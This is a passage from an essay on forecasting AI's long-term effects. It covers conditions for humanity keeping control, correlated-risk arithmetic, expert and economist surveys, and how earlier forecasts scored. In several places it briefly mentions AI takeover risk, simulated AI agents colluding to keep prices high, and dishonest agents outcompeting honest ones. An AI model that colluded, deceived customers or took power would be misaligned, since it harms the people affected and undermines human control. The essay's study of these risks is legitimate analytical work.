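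Finally, humanity might go extinct or lose control to AI before any of this happens. Assadi corrects for that by multiplying the result by the chance that neither happens first. If the chance of such an earlier disaster is 20 percent, an estimate of 50 percent falls to 40 percent. The lower figure does not mean a better outlook, because the ten points removed are cases of extinction or AI takeover.

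Assadi concludes that nobody can be very confident that humanity will choose its future without being very confident that at least one of three conditions will hold: world government, coordination or defensive advantage. This doesn't require high confidence in any one of them. Someone who gave each a 63 percent chance would get only about a 5 percent chance that all three fail. But they would have to keep giving defensive advantage a 63 percent chance even after learning that world government and coordination had both failed, which is hard to do.

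### When the conditions are linked

Multiplying three separate estimates is an easy mistake, because it ignores the word "given" in the formula. Suppose future technology is equally likely to favour attack or defence. If it favours attack, one power can conquer the rest more easily, which makes a world government more likely, but nobody can ignore their rivals.

| Chance of failure | If attack is favoured | If defence is favoured | Average |
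|---|---|---|---|
| World government | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Strong coordination | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Strong defensive advantage | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

The right answer is about 24 percent, the average of the two products. Multiplying the three averages, 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.55, gives 31 percent, which is too high because 0.55 is the chance that defensive advantage fails whether or not a world government forms. If none forms, the chance that technology favours defence rises from 50 to 64 percent. The chance that defensive advantage fails is then 0.42, and 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.42 is about 24 percent.

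Treating linked failures as independent can also make the estimated chance of both happening too low. If distrust between states makes both world government and coordination likely to fail, they will tend to fail together. Suppose a distrustful world and a trusting world are equally likely, and that world government and coordination each have a 90 percent chance of failing in the distrustful world and a 50 percent chance in the trusting one. If the failures are otherwise independent, both occur 53 percent of the time, while multiplying the average failure chances gives 49 percent.

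### Which uncertainties can shrink

Researchers can reduce some of the uncertainty by measuring how fast defenders repair software compared with how fast attackers break in. They can also study whether AI is speeding up AI research, though the evidence from the leading labs on this question is still contradictory. Evidence about interstellar war will not be available for a very long time.

Two 2024 forecasts of AI's effect on productivity used the same formula but reached very different answers because they put different numbers into it, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected 0.5 to 1.3 points. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate adds up to less than 1 percent, and Aghion and Bunel's to between 5 and 14 percent.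 Data on which tasks AI can do cheaply should bring such estimates closer together.

Other disputes are about which model is right. Ben Garfinkel has argued that wealth makes conflict less attractive, because rich people gain little from taking more, although it also means there is more to take. Assadi points out that this depends on human psychology, specifically how quickly people's desire for more wealth declines as they get richer. An AI agent that valued its billionth dollar as much as its first would not have this reason to avoid conflict. Evidence about how people behave cannot show which model is right for agents that do not exist yet, though tests of real AI agents may help as they take over more decisions.

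Some outcomes depend on choices that have not yet been made. Whether governments will sign and keep a treaty on AI, for example, depends on what their leaders decide, and a leader who only predicts the outcome ignores their own part in it. Assadi therefore separates the size of a risk from its tractability, meaning how much the best reasonable effort would reduce it. Two people who agree that the risk is 50 percent should make quite different decisions if one thinks an effort would cut it to 30 percent and the other thinks it would cut it only to 49.

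Evidence helps least with disagreements about what is good. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, an evolutionary future 20 and extinction nothing. Bostrom counts a permanent and drastic loss of potential as an existential catastrophe, so on these values the evolutionary future is one, even though many people might be glad to live in it. Someone else might value the evolutionary future at 70. Assadi considers whether such views could converge, either because the disagreements are about facts or because there are moral truths to find. Nobody can count on convergence, but it would also make coordination easier.

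### What history and simulations are worth

No world state has ever existed, but how strongly this counts against a future one depends on how a forecaster divides up the past. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple forecasting method, gives an event that has not happened in *n* periods a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Counting the last 50 centuries gives a chance of about 2 percent for the next century, while counting the three eras of foraging, farming and industry gives 20 percent for the next era. Assadi adds that for most of history nobody had the technology to govern the world, so most of those periods provide little evidence.

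The spread of farming shows that competition can override what people want, but a single case, which Assadi chose for its outcome, cannot show how often this happens. Economists who expect AI to change the economy slowly also pick cases that suit their view, such as electricity and the personal computer, which took decades to raise productivity.

Simulations of AI agents can show that a mechanism works, for instance that sellers' agents keep prices high when they can see each other's prices. But the experimenters choose how many sellers there are and what punishment they face, both of which a forecaster needs to predict. The agents also change quickly, as when new models refused to join the cartels that their predecessors had joined two months earlier.

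### What economists and AI researchers expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. Between October 2025 and February 2026, each gave forecasts for the American economy, both without any assumption about AI progress and assuming it would be slow, moderate or rapid. The economists gave an average 14 percent chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

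The table shows median forecasts for 2050.

| | Recent value | Economists, overall | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth owned by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |

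If the richest tenth owned 80 percent of all wealth, its average household would have 36 times as much as the average household outside it, up from 22 times now. Wealth in America was last that concentrated in the late 1930s. The superforecasters expected much less change, forecasting that the richest tenth would own 75 percent even if progress was rapid.

Workers as a group could earn more even if labour's share of income fell. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' growth forecasts imply an economy 25 percent larger in 2050 with rapid progress than in their overall forecast. If labour got 45 percent of the larger economy instead of 50 percent of the smaller one, total pay would be about 13 percent higher.

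The median forecasts come with a lot of uncertainty. For the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave an 80 percent chance that growth would be between 1 and 7 percent a year. The economists' pooled forecasts give about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults would be in the labour force, which has no precedent in modern America. This uncertainty helps explain how economists can make modest central forecasts and still be worried. In July 2026 hundreds of economists called for immediate action on AI's economic effects, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

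Karger and colleagues also examined the sources of uncertainty in forecasts of growth in 2030. About 84 percent of the variation came from economists' doubts about their own forecasts, 16 percent from disagreement about how AI of a given capability would affect the economy, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how capable AI would become. If so, better tests of AI models would do little to settle the disagreement, while studies of how firms use AI might do more.

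That conclusion is weaker for 2050. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so if two economists agree about 2030 but disagree about AI progress from 2030 to 2050, the method counts this as disagreement about economics. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one economist may have imagined AI slightly better than people while another imagined AI that was vastly better.

The medians may also be unreliable. Only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers also suspect that showing respondents historical data kept their forecasts too close to it. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which is not a forecast, reaches 15 percent as early as 2030, far above even the AI experts' 5.3 percent.

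The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on the same survey, also regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In June and July 2026, it asked the panel how rapid AI progress would affect rich and poor countries. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected growth in 2050 to reach 5 percent in advanced economies, compared with a recent trend of about 2 percent, and close to 6 percent in developing economies, compared with 4.4 percent in 2025. Some panellists thought AI would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, blocking the usual route out of poverty.

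### Forecasts of catastrophe and takeover

Surveys on the worst outcomes are harder to compare because they ask about different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the median expert also saw about a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

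Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers. The median answer was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, but 10 percent on one of four versions of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

None of these numbers is an estimate of AI takeover alone. An AI could take power without killing a tenth of humanity, and terrorists could use AI to kill that many without any AI taking power. The numbers also can't be used directly in Assadi's correction, which requires the chance of extinction or takeover before an evolutionary future can begin.

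Small differences in wording matter too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of panellists would eventually choose the rapid scenario for AI progress as the best description of 2030. In 2025 it reported their answer, 23 percent, as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, and AIgazine repeated this as "23% odds". A share is different from a chance, because someone certain that 23 percent of panellists would choose the scenario would also be nearly certain that most would not. After readers complained, the institute corrected its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*.

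### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasts for 2050 will take decades to score, but some shorter-term ones have already been scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, on their predictions for the end of 2025.

| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
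| Real software problems fixed | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks completed | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted AI's results on most tests of ability fairly well, but were much worse at predicting its effects on the world. Although half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, they underestimated revenue by almost half. They also expected the public to become far more worried than it did. Those who expected such AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a good score for one year does not show who is right about the long run.

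The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has more often underestimated the pace of AI progress than overestimated it. For one hard programming test, its median expert expected AI to solve 14 percent of the problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one set of problems soon after the survey closed, though the problems change and later sets may be harder.

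In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

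The 2025 panel also gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve or greatly help to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2030, and a 60 percent chance by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025)). In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). One such surprise proves little, since events given a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five. Several misses in the same direction are better evidence that the panel underestimates how fast AI's abilities will grow.

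In summer 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose by twice as much.

These forecasters underestimated how quickly AI abilities would improve, but that does not show that they would also underestimate the effects. They were never scored on whether agents would keep agreements, how gains would be divided, or whether one power would dominate. The closest economic measure they were scored on was revenue, and a company's revenue can grow a lot without much change in labour's share of income or the balance of power.

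### Observations that should change a forecast

People who decide what an event means only after it happens can fit almost anything to their existing view. In a pilot study, METR (2025) instead asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters in advance what they would expect under several hypothetical scenarios of AI progress. The table applies a similar approach to competition among AI agents.

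| Observation | What becomes more likely | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The leading lab's advantage in research output keeps growing | One dominant power | Rivals are keeping their best models private |
| Defenders repair flaws faster than attackers can use them | Several lasting powers, and people choosing their future | Attackers are saving their best methods |
| Rival states keep an AI treaty when cheating would pay | Agreement in place of competition | Inspectors are missing the cheating |
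| New generations of agents refuse to fix prices in real markets, even where punishment is unlikely | Competition within limits | Agents keep prices high without any agreement |
| Firms with honest agents lose customers to firms with dishonest ones | Selection against good values | The dishonest agents are better in other ways |
| Total pay falls while the economy grows | Gains going mostly to owners | More people are retiring |
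| Governments weaken voting rights as they rely less on workers' taxes | Power concentrating in few hands | The decline began before AI |

How far an observation should move a forecast depends on how much more likely it is in one kind of world than in another. In the example of linked conditions, a wave of successful attacks on well-defended systems might be four times as likely if technology favours attack as if it favours defence. Seeing such a wave would raise the chance of an attack-favouring world from 50 to 80 percent, and the lower bound on an evolutionary future from 24 to 33 percent. Equally strong evidence for defence would lower the bound to 14 percent. Even if it were certain which side technology favours, the bound would move only to 40 percent for attack or 7 percent for defence, because it would still be unclear whether governments can coordinate.

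Labour's share of income is easy to misread. It was at a record low in the United States in September 2026, but *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks the country's recent productivity gains came before any effect of AI. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok 2026) points out that in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the economy is 32 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI, which almost exactly makes up for labour's smaller share. Many workers are still out of work in that scenario, so a forecaster would need to watch total pay and how it is distributed among people, as well as labour's share.
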